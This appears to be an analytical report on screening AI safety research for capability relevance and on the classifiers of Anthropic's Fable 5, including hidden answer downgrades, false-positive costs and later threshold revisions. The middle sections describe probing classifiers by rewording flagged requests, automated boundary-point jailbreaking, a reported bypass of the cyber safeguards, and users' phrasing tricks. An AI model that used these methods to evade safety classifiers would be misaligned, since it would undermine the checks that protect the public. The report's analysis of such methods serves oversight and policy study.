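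The approval delay was probably short. Five agents tried more than 150 methods against deception in at most 48 hours, so each method took an agent at most about 1.6 hours on average, including approval, training and scoring. If every method had waited 1.9 days for human review, as flagged items do at the 90% setting in the worked example, each agent would have had time for about one.

### Three outputs under two definitions

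A broad definition of "capability-relevant" covers any method, dataset or code that someone could plausibly adapt to improve a model at ordinary tasks. A narrow definition might cover only those that are not already public and have produced a measured gain in general ability or training efficiency on a model comparable to those that companies sell. Some outputs from these studies are capability-relevant under the broad definition but not the narrow one.

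EM Posterior, the April method that the researchers tried on Claude Sonnet 4, is designed to correct unreliable labels. It first has the untrained student choose the better of two answers, using several wordings of the question and both orders of the answers. It then estimates how often the teacher's labels are wrong on different kinds of example, and combines the student's choices with the teacher's label to estimate the probability that each answer is better. The student trains on these probabilities, and the process repeats twice with the improved student.

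A broad definition would flag this method, because companies train models on predictions of which answers people prefer, and getting good predictions from poor labels would save them money. A narrow definition would not flag it, because the evidence came from a small model and the gain on Sonnet 4 was within the noise. But a reviewer who saw the method before the Sonnet 4 trial could not have known the trial's result. Getting that result took an experiment on a production system, and it was still inconclusive, since Wen and colleagues suspect they had not drawn out the model's own judgement well enough. A review of this kind could take much longer than reading the method.

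The agents' best method for reducing deception, Truth-Conditional Continuation Routing, was meant to keep a model truthful under pressure. Gemma-2-2B, the model they were retraining, would state a fact correctly when asked plainly, then contradict it when the user offered a tip or put a false statement in the text. The agent built pairs of examples that were identical except that one contained a true statement and the other a false one. The model learned to continue from the true statement and correct the false one, with its own earlier answers as the training targets. Further examples taught it to keep following legitimate instructions.

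A broad definition would probably flag this too, because a model that is harder to mislead with text is more useful for ordinary work. A narrow definition would not, because the model learned no new facts and the reported deception method lowered its score for following instructions by roughly ten points. The main idea was also close to the best human proposal for the same problem, and both drew on published work, so holding back the write-up would have kept little from anyone already following the field.

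Claude Sonnet 5's winning dataset for the early version of Opus 4.8 achieved much of the effect of alignment training with about 2,400 examples, built from simple templates and public data. Anthropic described it as roughly 15,000 times more efficient than the company's production alignment procedure.

This is the only one of the three results that a narrow definition might flag, because it came from a production-grade model and concerned the cost of training. Whether it counts depends on whether cheaper alignment is a capability gain. It is an indirect one if the company spends the savings on making models more capable, but a reviewer would need to know how much the production procedure costs to judge whether the savings matter. The efficiency figure is also less impressive than it sounds, because the experiment covered only ten failures and full alignment training has to cover many more.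 I would release the result, because safety teams at other laboratories could learn a great deal from knowing that such a small dataset can work. If there were a real concern, I would hold back only the examples.

The broad definition therefore flags all three outputs, and the narrow one flags at most one. Most of the other August methods would probably fall under the broad definition too. For example, 63% of them included a component to preserve the model's general abilities, which would be useful to almost anyone retraining a model. At ten minutes each, reading all 1,601 methods would take one person about 267 hours, or nearly seven working weeks.

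A reviewer could save time by ruling on a technique once instead of on every method that uses it. This would work well for sycophancy, where 98% of the methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. But a small change within a familiar technique can matter a great deal. When Chen and colleagues limited the sycophancy agents to ordinary training on example answers, the best method closed 4.5% of the gap. When they also allowed training the model to match a teacher version of itself, the best method closed 18.7%. A single ruling on "training the model on its own answers" might have covered both methods.

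The timing of the screen also affects which definition a laboratory can use. The agents wrote their mini-papers before training and left out all results, so nobody could adjust the explanation to fit the outcome. At that stage, a classifier could recognise a technique that might improve capabilities, but it could not check for a measured gain. To use the narrow definition, a laboratory has to let the experiment run first and screen the result before other agents see it.

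### Excluding methods that harm capability

Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, school mathematics or ability to follow instructions. Without this check, agents could make a model look safer by making it less useful. The check also leaves the methods a company could most easily adopt, which makes them commercially valuable and more attractive to copy.

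Passing the check does not make these methods capability gains, because the check rejected methods that lowered scores but did not reward methods that raised them. It was also quite loose, since a drop usually had to exceed 11 to 13 percentage points to count as clear damage. All ten reported methods lowered the score for following instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. Under the narrow definition, passing the check is very weak evidence for flagging a method, and the lower scores are evidence against it.

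The measurements could still help a capability screen. The evaluator already tests every trained model on the three abilities, so a laboratory could automatically hold any method that produces a large improvement in one of them. This would take little extra work and require no judgement about the write-up. It would miss improvements too small to stand out from the noise, and improvements in abilities that the evaluator doesn't test, such as programming.

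### Releasing the code

Anthropic released code from both studies, including the April environment with its datasets and baselines. Swapping the benchmark would be especially easy in the August code, which already runs a mathematics test on every submission. Someone who wanted better mathematics scores could make that test the target and either use the safety benchmarks as the check or drop them.

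The release may have made little difference, because most of the work depends on the agent, and anyone with access to a strong agent could build a similar loop. Chen and colleagues also cite PostTrainBench, a separate project that tests whether agents can automate the later stages of training a language model, so the general idea was already public. The release also lets outside safety researchers repeat the experiments and try the agents on other failures. I think this justifies releasing a system that trains small models for half an hour at a time, though the case would be weaker for one that worked on leading models.

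The researchers wrote up some of the most transferable findings themselves, so a screen limited to the agents' output would have missed them. Wen and colleagues report that agents did worse when they had to follow a fixed sequence of steps, and better when each had a local copy of the others' findings to browse. Both lessons would apply just as well to agents doing capabilities research. Neither study mentions a capability review before publication, so the decision to publish reveals little about how Anthropic weighed the risk.

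### Would capability review compete with checking for errors?

Someone also has to check whether the agents' results are correct. *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, argues that this could be very difficult even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone. A laboratory will eventually want to estimate how likely its next model is to be secretly pursuing its own aims. It cannot safely release a dangerous model to see what happens, so it has to rely on indirect evidence, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models. But people make systematic errors when judging how much this evidence shows about the real model, and there is no clear standard for whether they have judged well.

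Agents could make this problem worse. Training on human approval teaches them to produce work that people find convincing, so the remaining errors will tend to be the ones reviewers miss. Some will be errors no human would make, such as giving a test file a name from which the model can tell it is being tested. Agents built on the same model may also share blind spots. If ten of their papers agree because they all rely on the same mistaken assumption, a reviewer who treats them as independent evidence will be far too confident. In most sciences, later work eventually exposes such mistakes, but here a laboratory might deploy the dangerous model before that happens.

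Capability review would then seem to compete for the same scarce experts, and the two jobs certainly require some of the same knowledge. For example, a safety researcher deciding whether to rely on EM Posterior and a reviewer deciding whether to release it would both want to know whether it works on larger models.

The argument is weaker for the kind of work in these two studies. The researchers relied on benchmarks for most of the checking, and Wen and colleagues write that they spent "far less time" understanding and verifying the agents' solutions than they would have spent devising them. Much of the human effort in August went into choosing the tests. Before accepting a benchmark, the researchers inspected about 25 of its examples and 25 model responses by hand. Capability review would add to the workload here, but it would displace little expert reading of individual methods because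 not much was being done.

Even so, a good benchmark score doesn't remove the need for expert judgement. Wen and colleagues found tricks they had not anticipated. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study*, a post about three such projects at Arcadia Impact, warns that the metrics agents optimise often fail to capture what the task is meant to achieve. Most alignment research is harder to score than these problems, which the researchers chose partly because they could measure success. Competition for experts would therefore be strongest in the research that most needs their judgement.

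A laboratory could ask its capabilities researchers to do the capability reviews instead. They would often be better at recognising a useful training trick, and safety experts would be free to look for errors. But this would show each sensitive finding to the people most able to use it, which defeats much of the purpose of compartmentalization. A small group of reviewers who do not work on the laboratory's next model would reduce that risk, although they might gradually become worse at judging what matters for capabilities.

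The same person could also answer both questions in one reading, which would save time on mini-papers because a reviewer has to understand the method either way. Checking for errors would sometimes settle the capability question too, since a gain that came from a lucky random seed is no use to capabilities researchers either. The saving is smaller when a full check requires new experiments. In those cases it makes sense to ask first whether the finding would matter for capabilities if it were true, and to release it to other safety teams if the answer is clearly no.

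The competition for reviewers' time matters more when they are already busy. Suppose the reviewers in the worked example had to spend a tenth of their time checking for errors. At the 80% setting, the average wait would rise only from about 0.3 days to 0.4. At the 90% setting, the system would flag 46.4 items a week and the reviewers could clear only 45, so the backlog would grow without limit.

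## Claude Fable 5's limits on AI development work

Anthropic did not screen the output of either study for capability relevance, but it does screen its customers' requests for something similar. In June 2026 it released Claude Fable 5 with a classifier meant to detect attempts to develop advanced language models. The classifier is applied to outside users' requests, not to the findings of a laboratory's own researchers. Flagged requests are not queued for review, so safety researchers get weaker answers rather than delayed ones. In the first version, they also couldn't tell which answers were weaker.

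### A safeguard that users could not see

Fable 5 came out on 9 June. It has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic gave only to vetted partners, but adds extra safeguards for general use. The launch announcement listed three subjects that would trigger these safeguards: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (extracting a model's outputs to train another one). An older model, Claude Opus 4.8, would then answer instead, and the user would see a notice.

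Anthropic disclosed a fourth subject, "frontier LLM development", only in the system card, a 319-page document about the model's safety tests. The term refers to work on the most advanced large language models. The card's examples were pipelines for pretraining (the first and largest stage of training), infrastructure for spreading training over many chips, and the design of the chips themselves. Fable 5 would still answer these requests itself, but less effectively and without telling the user. A forum post, *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026), reproduces the card's original passage.

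Anthropic named three possible methods. It could modify the prompt, for instance by adding an instruction hidden from the user. It could use a steering vector, a set of numbers added to the model's internal activity to push its behaviour in one direction. Or it could use parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which changes a model's behaviour by training a small number of existing or added values. The passage did not specify how much worse the answers would be. Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

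Anthropic's main reason for the limits was that Fable 5 might speed up other developers whose safeguards didn't match the risks of what they were building, though it said it was unsure how severe this danger was. It also noted that its terms of service already banned customers from using Claude to develop competing models. A technical limit would reach the developers most willing to ignore those terms. A spokesperson later added a national security reason, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*. The United States and its allies lead in advanced chips and the software that runs on them, and Anthropic did not want Claude to help adversaries improve their own.

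Some of these reasons would justify broader screening than others. Concern about the overall pace of AI progress applies to anyone whose work advances it, including Anthropic. The ban on competing models applies only to competitors, and the point about chips applies to a much smaller group. An academic who studies how small models represent facts poses little danger on any of these grounds, but may write code that closely resembles a competitor's.

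The same system card describes Mythos 5 as not close to replacing Anthropic's own researchers. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger thezvi noticed a tension between this description and the new limits. The two are compatible, because a model can speed up many small tasks without replacing anyone. But Anthropic was evidently prepared to restrict outsiders well before it considered the model capable of automating AI research.

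### Objections and the reversal

Researchers found the passage within hours. Some objected to the restriction itself. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast.ai, argued that if the aim was to slow the frontier, the company with the best model should stop using it for frontier research and let everyone else use it. Behnam Neyshabur, who used to co-lead Anthropic's effort to develop an AI scientist, thought that concentrating such capabilities would slow science. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, wrote that the policy greatly strengthened the argument that AI safety had been "hype to justify monopolistic behavior by labs". Goldman (2026) collected these reactions in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*.

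Others objected mostly to the secrecy. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, accepted that Anthropic was within its rights to restrict cybersecurity and biology openly, but asked why it had not built a visible classifier for AI research too. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reported that critics also worried academics could no longer benchmark the model. A benchmark score means little if the model's performance may have been limited on an unknown share of the questions.

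Late on Wednesday 10 June, the day after the launch, Anthropic reversed the policy. Flagged requests would now visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, and developers using the API would receive a reason for each refusal. A spokesperson apologised and said the company had made "the wrong tradeoff". On 11 June, Anthropic rewrote the passage in its system card.

Lambert welcomed the change but did not think it restored the lost trust. In *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude*, Willison (2026) wanted Anthropic to drop this category of refusal entirely. Thezvi considered the matter mostly solved, and argued that Anthropic had legitimate reasons to keep rivals from building on its best model.

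The safeguard had only just become visible when Fable 5 went offline. On 12 June the US government barred foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended the model for everyone and restored it on 1 July (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). The order reportedly followed warnings that Amazon researchers had bypassed the model's cyber safeguards (Center for AI Safety, *AISN #75*). Any experience of the visible safeguard therefore comes almost entirely from July onwards.

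### Why a visible classifier has to be broader

When Anthropic announced that it would make the safeguards visible, it explained why they had been invisible. Users can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. An invisible one "can be targeted more narrowly", so Anthropic could release the model quickly with very few false positives. The company warned that visible safeguards would produce more false positives while it improved the classifiers.

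An attacker can use a notice to find ways around a classifier by repeatedly rewording a flagged request, checking whether the notice disappears, and keeping the changes that helped. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* describes boundary-point jailbreaking, a method from the UK AI Security Institute that automates this procedure. It gradually changes prompts according to whether the classifier flags them, and it found general ways around Anthropic's classifiers. Without a notice, the attacker has to judge whether a plausible answer is slightly worse than it should be, which is slow and uncertain.

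Probing moves relevant requests to just below the threshold, where they mix with harmless ones. To catch them, the laboratory has to lower the threshold, which also flags those harmless requests. It would not have to do this if nobody could probe the classifier.

Harmless users reword their requests too. Thezvi quotes an interpretability researcher who claimed Fable worked for him if he wrote "for safety reasons" every six words and never used "improve". Another user had been removing all mentions of red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) and adversaries from a project. Thezvi suspects both were mostly joking. If researchers did this routinely, their notes would become harder for colleagues to follow, and people building competing models could learn the same vocabulary.

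The case for secrecy is weaker against the best-resourced adversaries. One commenter on the forum post expected a state-backed group to spend a few hours studying the weakened answers and then treat them like open refusals. Another replied that someone who had never seen the full model do AI research might not recognise the weakened one. The reply has some force. If the full model solved 70% of a set of tasks and the weakened one 60%, telling them apart with reasonable confidence would take roughly 350 attempts with each. The adversary would also need tasks of similar difficulty that it knew the safeguard did not affect. A government could run that test, but a doctoral student who wanted to know whether a bad answer was deliberate probably could not.

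The post also raises the question of why Anthropic did not use silence for cybersecurity, where the danger seems greater, if silence is more robust. Silently weakened help may do more damage there, but safety research has the same problem. A defender who asks Fable to check a program for flaws and is told there are none may release a vulnerable program. Similarly, a researcher who gets a subtly weaker test for deception may conclude that a model is honest when it isn't, whereas an open refusal would only delay the work.

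Anthropic could also have delayed the launch until it had a classifier that was both visible and precise, but it chose speed both times. It wrote in the revised passage of its *System Card* (2026) that it had put robustness and coverage first "in order to launch Fable more quickly", and would improve precision later. Thezvi defended this, arguing that users who lost Fable on some requests would otherwise have had no Fable at all. On that view, earlier access meant accepting the false positives, and safety researchers were still better off than before the launch.

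### What 0.03% of traffic means

The safeguard would affect three requests in 10,000 on average, but its effect would be uneven across organisations. About 30% of the affected organisations' requests would have been weakened if those organisations sent 0.1% of all traffic, compared with 1% if they were heavy users who sent 3%. Anthropic's two percentages are consistent with either case, so a laboratory that trained models could not use them to work out what share of its own requests would be affected.

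The figure was also a forecast for the hidden classifier. Anthropic removed it from the system card when it switched to the visible classifier, and did not add a new estimate. The visible classifier should flag more, given the warning about false positives. A rate of 0.05% of traffic, for example, would be two thirds higher than the original estimate of 0.03%. If none of the extra flags were correct, at least 40% of all flags would be false positives. But the increase could also come from more people using the model for AI development, or from counting requests differently, so the two percentages alone would not show that the classifier had become less accurate.

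Neither number is comparable with the larger ones that circulated at launch. Anthropic announced that more than 95% of Fable sessions involved no fallback, and thezvi estimated that the safeguards fired on something like 5% of ordinary queries. Those figures mostly reflect the cybersecurity and biology classifiers, and Anthropic's figure counts sessions, which can each contain many requests. A user who was frequently downgraded in June had probably triggered one of those two classifiers.

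### Hesitation and loss in safety research

*Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* describes its author's conversations with many friends in safety research during the first 24 hours. Almost none of them could tell whether their work would trigger the safeguard, and they were "extremely hesitant" to use Fable. The post names three areas close to the boundary. Researchers in safety pretraining change what a model learns at the start, for example by filtering dangerous material from its data. Those in safety post-training change its behaviour afterwards, as Chen and colleagues' agents did. Interpretability researchers often use the same tools that developers use to build and debug a network.

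Lambert reached a similar conclusion about his own field, writing that he could not trust the best available model for building models. He regards that work as a contribution to a safe transition to powerful AI. Whether it counts as safety research depends on the definition, and a classifier that reads only the request cannot settle the question.

These reports show that some researchers hesitated, but not how much research was lost. The friends of one author are not a representative sample. The direct loss from the hidden version was probably tiny, because Anthropic abandoned it after about a day and a half and researchers could keep using Opus 4.8, the company's main public model until that week. Nobody appears to have compared safety researchers' output with and without the safeguard, and such a short period would have made the comparison nearly useless.

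Over a longer period, the hesitation could have done much more harm than the safeguard itself. In an example with invented figures, a researcher makes 1,000 requests and gains one unit of value from each that Fable answers instead of Opus. If a hidden classifier weakens 1% of the answers to the level of Opus, a researcher who keeps using Fable loses 10 units, while one who stops because any answer might be weakened loses all 1,000. With a visible classifier that flags 5% of requests, both would keep using Fable and lose 50 units, because they would know the other 95% of answers were sound. The hidden classifier therefore loses less value on average only if fewer than about 4% of researchers stop using Fable.

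Thezvi made the same argument less formally. If the safeguard affected 0.03% of queries but people worried about 3%, they would worry about 100 queries for every one affected. He thought this far worse than an open downgrade in 0.3% of cases.

The basic rule for setting a threshold leaves out this loss. In that rule, C is the loss from wrongly holding one harmless item, and an item that the system doesn't flag causes no loss. But when flags are hidden, even unflagged users have to check their results or avoid the tool. Reducing false positives does little for them unless they can confirm the reduction. A laboratory that secretly held back findings from its own safety teams would create the same problem, because researchers would no longer know whether a colleague had found nothing or the findings had been withheld.

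Fallback has the opposite effect on C. When a request is wrongly flagged, the user loses only the difference between Fable and Opus on that request, which may be small. One commenter on the forum post was checking possibly faulty mathematics in a published machine learning paper when Fable downgraded him to Opus 4.8. He said the work was high quality and that he would not have known about the switch without the notice. If most false positives are like this, the rule supports a lower threshold than it would for a system that refuses outright. The difference will be larger on long, difficult projects, where Fable's advantage is supposed to be greatest.

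### Complaints as a way to correct the classifier

The forum post's first concern is that users cannot complain about a flag they never see. Anthropic's earlier classifiers had often flagged harmless requests, and they improved after users reported these mistakes. With hidden flags, Anthropic would lose these reports and much of its incentive to make the classifiers more precise. It could also widen the safeguard over time without anyone outside noticing. Users might find the model a little worse at some tasks, but they could not tell whether the cause was a broader safeguard or an ordinary decline in quality.

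Anthropic could still have read a sample of flagged requests, and its policy of keeping Fable data for 30 days would have given it time. A random sample of 200 would be enough to estimate the share of flags that were false positives to within about seven percentage points. Misses would be far harder to find because they are scattered through all the unflagged traffic. But an employee who reads a request for help with a training script may not be able to tell whether it comes from a safety project. The person who wrote the request can explain, if they know that the classifier flagged it.

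Complaints about visible flags tend to push the flagging threshold up. When flags are hidden, the complaints stop, and the company sets the threshold based on its own view of the danger. Neither arrangement is reliable. Complaints overrepresent people who know how to complain, and a developer of a competing model can file one as easily as a safety researcher can.

After the reversal, Anthropic asked users to report mistakes through a feedback command in its coding tool, a thumbs-down button in its apps or an appeal form for API requests. An example from a different classifier suggests that visible mistakes can be fixed quickly. The day after launch, a writer for Understanding AI asked Fable "What is protein?" and the question triggered a downgrade. The model answered normally by the time the article appeared, though the article does not establish whether a complaint prompted the correction.

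Visible flags also let outsiders test the classifier themselves. When an API refusal falls under one of Anthropic's named categories, the response includes the category name, which is "frontier_llm" for this safeguard. A safety organisation could assemble 1,000 ordinary requests from interpretability and post-training projects, submit them each month and count how many come back with that label. The count would give an independent false positive rate for the people most likely to be affected. With the hidden version, the same test would have required judging the quality of every answer.

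### The safeguard in late 2026

Anthropic's *Fable 5 fallback billing guide*, from launch day, lists three refusal categories, none for AI development. By mid-June, Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* had added a "frontier_llm" category, with a warning, still there in November, that harmless machine learning work could also trigger it.

The description of what the safeguard covers has also changed. An October copy of Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* refers to "a narrow set" of tasks. Its examples are infrastructure for training across many chips, machine-learning chip design, and developing kernels (the low-level programs that carry out a model's calculations on a chip) for certain non-standard chips. Pretraining pipelines, which were on the June list, no longer appear.

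If the new list reflects what the classifier does, it is good news for most safety researchers. Filtering pretraining data was close to the main focus of the June description but is well outside the new list, and interpretability researchers seldom do the chip design that the new list mentions. A safety team that trains larger models across many chips is still doing something on the list. The addition of kernels fits the national security reason better than the worry about the general pace of AI, so Anthropic may now be more concerned with foreign chip programmes. However, both lists only give examples, which Anthropic could change without changing the classifier.

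Material that the user did not write can also trigger a flag. The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, search results and its memory of earlier conversations. An interpretability researcher whose project folder contains someone else's distributed training code could trigger the safeguard with an unrelated question. In Anthropic's apps, the conversation then stays on Opus until the user switches back, after which the same material may trigger another fallback.

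These details affect automated research more than they affect a person typing questions. Anthropic doesn't switch API users to another model automatically unless they have enabled fallback. Without it, a refusal arrives as a technically successful response that may contain no text, and an agent whose program doesn't check for refusals could record an empty result and carry on. If fallback is enabled, later requests in that conversation can go directly to the older model for about an hour. A single false positive early in a long run might then change which model does most of the work. The response names the model that answered, so a team that checks can exclude or rerun those results.

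#### False positives and billing

Anthropic now charges for some requests that it refuses before producing any output, in order to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards. The charge applies to three categories, including AI development. According to the help page, these categories had Anthropic's lowest false positive rates as of September 2026. The developer documentation refers instead to "low volumes of false positives".

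These claims are encouraging, but a safety researcher can infer less from them than it may seem. If the classifier flagged 3,000 of ten million requests, or 0.03%, and half of those flags were wrong, the 1,500 mistakes would be about 0.015% of all harmless requests, which is excellent by most standards. But if all the mistakes fell on 100,000 harmless requests about training models, the rate for those requests would be 1.5%, a hundred times higher. Anthropic hasn't published the share of flags that are wrong or the rate of mistaken flags for machine learning work, and it describes its rates only in comparison with its other categories.

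The comparison also does not show the cause. Anthropic may have improved the classifier, narrowed its target, or both, and AI development may be easier to recognise than offensive hacking. Still, if the company's September measurements are right, the broad classifier became more accurate than Anthropic implied in June, when it warned that visibility would bring more false positives.

Charging for refused requests makes probing only slightly more expensive. At launch, Fable 5 cost $10 per million input tokens (word fragments), so 10,000 short probes of about 400 tokens each would cost roughly $40. A researcher's coding agent might send 200,000 tokens of project files with one request, and a refusal would then cost about $2 before any discount for repeated text. The answer from the fallback model costs extra. An honest user with a large project can therefore pay far more per refusal than an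 attacker with short prompts. Refused requests also count against usage limits, which may deter attackers more than the price does.

### Would an exemption for safety researchers work?

Anthropic relaxes some of its other safeguards for people it has vetted. Its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, dated 1 September, describes a verification programme for the life sciences and a plan to extend access similarly for cybersecurity. Neither that description nor the help pages mention an equivalent for AI safety research. A safety researcher whose work triggers the safeguard can rephrase the request, accept the fallback or send feedback.

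An exemption might suit this safeguard particularly well. A dangerous biological protocol is dangerous whoever asks for it, so vetting requires a difficult judgement about trust. Help with distributed training worries Anthropic mainly because it might reach a developer without adequate safeguards or an adversary's chip industry. Anthropic can resolve much of that concern by checking which organisation is asking. A university group that studies small open models is not going to release a competitor to Claude, and Anthropic could confirm this without reading the group's requests.

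The argument is weaker where much safety research happens. Other AI companies have large safety teams that share code, computers and colleagues with the people building competing models, so exempting those teams would give rivals an obvious way around the restriction. Open-model developers such as Lambert are hard to classify, because anyone can use the methods they publish, including the adversaries Anthropic has in mind. An exemption would also let Anthropic choose which outside researchers, including its critics, can use its best public model at full strength.

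A narrower version of the programme would limit which tasks are allowed as well as who gets access. Anthropic could let vetted groups use Fable for interpretability and post-training on models below a certain size, and keep the limits on chip design for everyone. The groups would have to accept some monitoring, and small teams would find the application a burden. The programme would hardly be worth running if the false positive rate for such work is already very low, which Anthropic could show by publishing the rate.

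## How Anthropic tightened one classifier and loosened another

In the two months after Fable 5's launch, Anthropic also revised two of the model's other classifiers and publicly explained why. It made the cybersecurity classifier stricter in June and the biology classifier more lenient in August. Both classifiers look for dangerous knowledge in users' requests, so they are only a comparison for the screening of research findings. The revisions still show what can lead a developer to change a threshold once people depend on the system.

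### The safety margin

Anthropic divides cybersecurity requests into four categories. Prohibited uses, such as help with ransomware, benefit attackers far more than defenders. High-risk dual use includes penetration testing (breaking into a system with its owner's permission) and writing exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw). Security professionals do this work every day, but Fable 5 blocks it because the classifier cannot identify users or verify that they are authorized. Low-risk dual use includes finding flaws that other available models can also find. Benign use includes debugging, installing patches and reading logs.

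The safety margin covers a large part of the low-risk category and some benign requests. Anthropic knows that most requests in the margin are harmless but blocks them anyway, so a request "has to look very clearly safe" to get through. A dangerous request that the classifier scores somewhat too low will still fall inside the margin and be blocked. A jailbreak that lowers the score only slightly will unlock only requests from the margin, which are probably harmless.

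Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. It considered the underlying model better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts, and it wanted to release the model's other abilities without waiting for a more precise classifier. The basic rule for setting a threshold supports a larger margin even if the classifier is no worse than before, because a miss does more harm when the model is more capable, while falling back to Opus keeps the harm from a false positive fairly low.

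### June: a stricter cyber classifier

The government order of 12 June resulted from a bypass in which the Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic then trained a new classifier aimed at this behaviour. By 30 June, when the government lifted the restrictions, the classifier was blocking the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

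Those extra false positives were in work that Anthropic itself lists as benign. They also matter for automated safety research, because agents that run experiments spend much of their time writing and debugging code.

By Anthropic's account, the bypass had exposed nothing dangerous. Several weaker models could find the same flaws, every model the company tested could write the same demonstration, and the technique had reached a task inside the safety margin. Anthropic had an obvious interest in describing the incident this way, and the government may have had unpublished concerns. If the account is right, better screening would have prevented almost no harm, and the bypass alone did not justify a lower threshold. But Anthropic could not offer the model to anyone while the order stood, so even a large increase in false positives would have been worth accepting to restore access.

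The incident also shows a weakness of safety margins. When a company blocks harmless requests as a precaution, outsiders may later treat any gap in the precaution as a failure of the safeguard. If the company then closes each gap with a new classifier, it blocks even more harmless requests than the original margin did.

The government stayed involved after the order. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. He reportedly stated in a letter that the company had agreed to look for security risks, collaborate on future releases and tell the government about malicious activity.

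Two months later, Anthropic allowed much of what the June classifier had been trained to block. Its 1 September announcement, *Made with Fable 5.1*, says the new model may look for software vulnerabilities but not write exploits for them. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, could expect about 60% fewer interventions per session from the cyber safeguards. The announcement also describes this change as 60% fewer false positives. The two claims differ because some of the drop came from allowing requests that the old rules deliberately blocked, which does not require a more accurate classifier.

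It is also unclear whether coders were interrupted less often in September than at launch, because Anthropic never published how much the June revision had increased interruptions. If the revision had multiplied them by 2.5, a 60% cut would only have returned them to their launch level.

### August: a more lenient biology classifier

Fable 5 launched with almost all biology questions blocked, including questions about symptoms and lab results. This was awkward because Anthropic was also promoting the model for drug discovery, as pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reported in June. Anthropic expected the block to frustrate users but accepted this because the alternative was to delay the whole model by weeks or months.

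Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (7 August 2026) describes how the company revised the classifier. Staff spent several weeks rewriting its "constitution", the written rules for what to allow and what to block, and described harmless uses in detail. They asked experts inside and outside the company for comments on the changes. They then produced new training data from the revised rules, retrained the classifier, and checked that it would "still generally trigger" on harmful requests and dual-use research.

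In Anthropic's tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%. People asking about their health or studying biology benefited most, and clinicians could also get more help. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to an Opus model, so Fable 5 remained unsuitable for professional biology research and drug development.

If the 85% figure covers all biology fallbacks, the new classifier still blocks at most 15% of the requests that the launch classifier blocked. For each request that Anthropic still wanted to stop, the launch classifier would then have stopped more than five that Anthropic was later willing to answer. The September announcement describes the figure more narrowly, as a fall in how often the safeguards fired on harmless questions about elementary biology and medicine. If such questions had made up only half of all biology fallbacks, an 85% fall in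 them would have reduced the total by a little over 40%.

Anthropic did not publish the share of dangerous requests that the classifier missed before or after the revision, and "generally" could cover a wide range. Even a large rise in misses might barely affect the reported fall in fallbacks. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 fallbacks at launch came from dual-use research, and that the new classifier missed 10% of such requests where the old one had missed 1%. This tenfold rise in misses would change the reported fall by less than one percentage point.

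Anthropic's diagram shows the boundary moving so that more requests pass, while in the text Anthropic says the classifier got better at distinguishing harmless questions from dual-use ones. Both are probably true, but readers cannot tell how much each contributed without miss rates.

### Why the two revisions went differently

| | Cybersecurity, June | Biology, August |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | An outside report of a bypass, then a government order | Blocks on harmless questions, which Anthropic had expected |
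| Time taken | 18 days from the order | 59 days from launch, including several weeks on the rules |
| Who forced the change | The US government | Nobody; Anthropic chose to make it |
| Figure published | Share of attempts with the reported technique that it blocks | Fall in biology fallbacks |
| Figure missing | Increase in false positives | Miss rate before and after |

In both cases, Anthropic published a number for what had improved but only a general description of what might have become worse. The two numbers are not comparable, because the 99% refers to a single technique and the 85% to a broad class of questions. A laboratory that wanted its researchers to trust a revision would need to report both error rates each time, on the same test items.

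The stricter classifier may have been quicker to build because it only had to recognise one reported behaviour, whereas a more lenient biology classifier had to allow many kinds of question and still block every dangerous kind. Greater pressure probably also sped up the work, since the June order had taken the product away from every user, while a biologist who disliked the August boundary could only send feedback.

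That imbalance contradicts the expectation that complaints will gradually push a threshold up. Complaints did come before the August revision, but in June a single reported miss outweighed them because someone outside the company had found it and the government could act on it. Inside a laboratory, nobody with that much power is likely to press for action on misses unless management gives someone the job.

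Outside checking was also stronger for cybersecurity than for biology. Researchers from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, tested the cyber safeguards from before and after the June revision. Anthropic reports that they found both versions extraordinarily strong, which makes it harder to tell how much the new classifier added. For Fable 5.1, the company commissioned tests of the cyber safeguards from two outside organisations. In biology, outside experts commented on the rules, but Anthropic's announcement mentions no outside test of the resulting classifier. *Review of the CB risk determination*, a forum post from September, criticises Anthropic for disclosing no independent assessment of Mythos 5.1's chemical and biological risks, although the company had shown outside reviewers a near-final version for risks such as autonomy. That criticism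 concerns what the model can do without safeguards, so it does not address the classifier's accuracy.

### Different thresholds for different people

Anthropic has addressed the remaining false positives mainly by relaxing the safeguards for people it has checked. The same rule that sets the general threshold can justify this. Suppose that 2% of requests of a certain kind come from attackers when anyone can ask, but only 0.02% do when the user belongs to a vetted security team. A system that blocks anything with more than a 1% chance of harm should block such a request from the public but answer it for the team.

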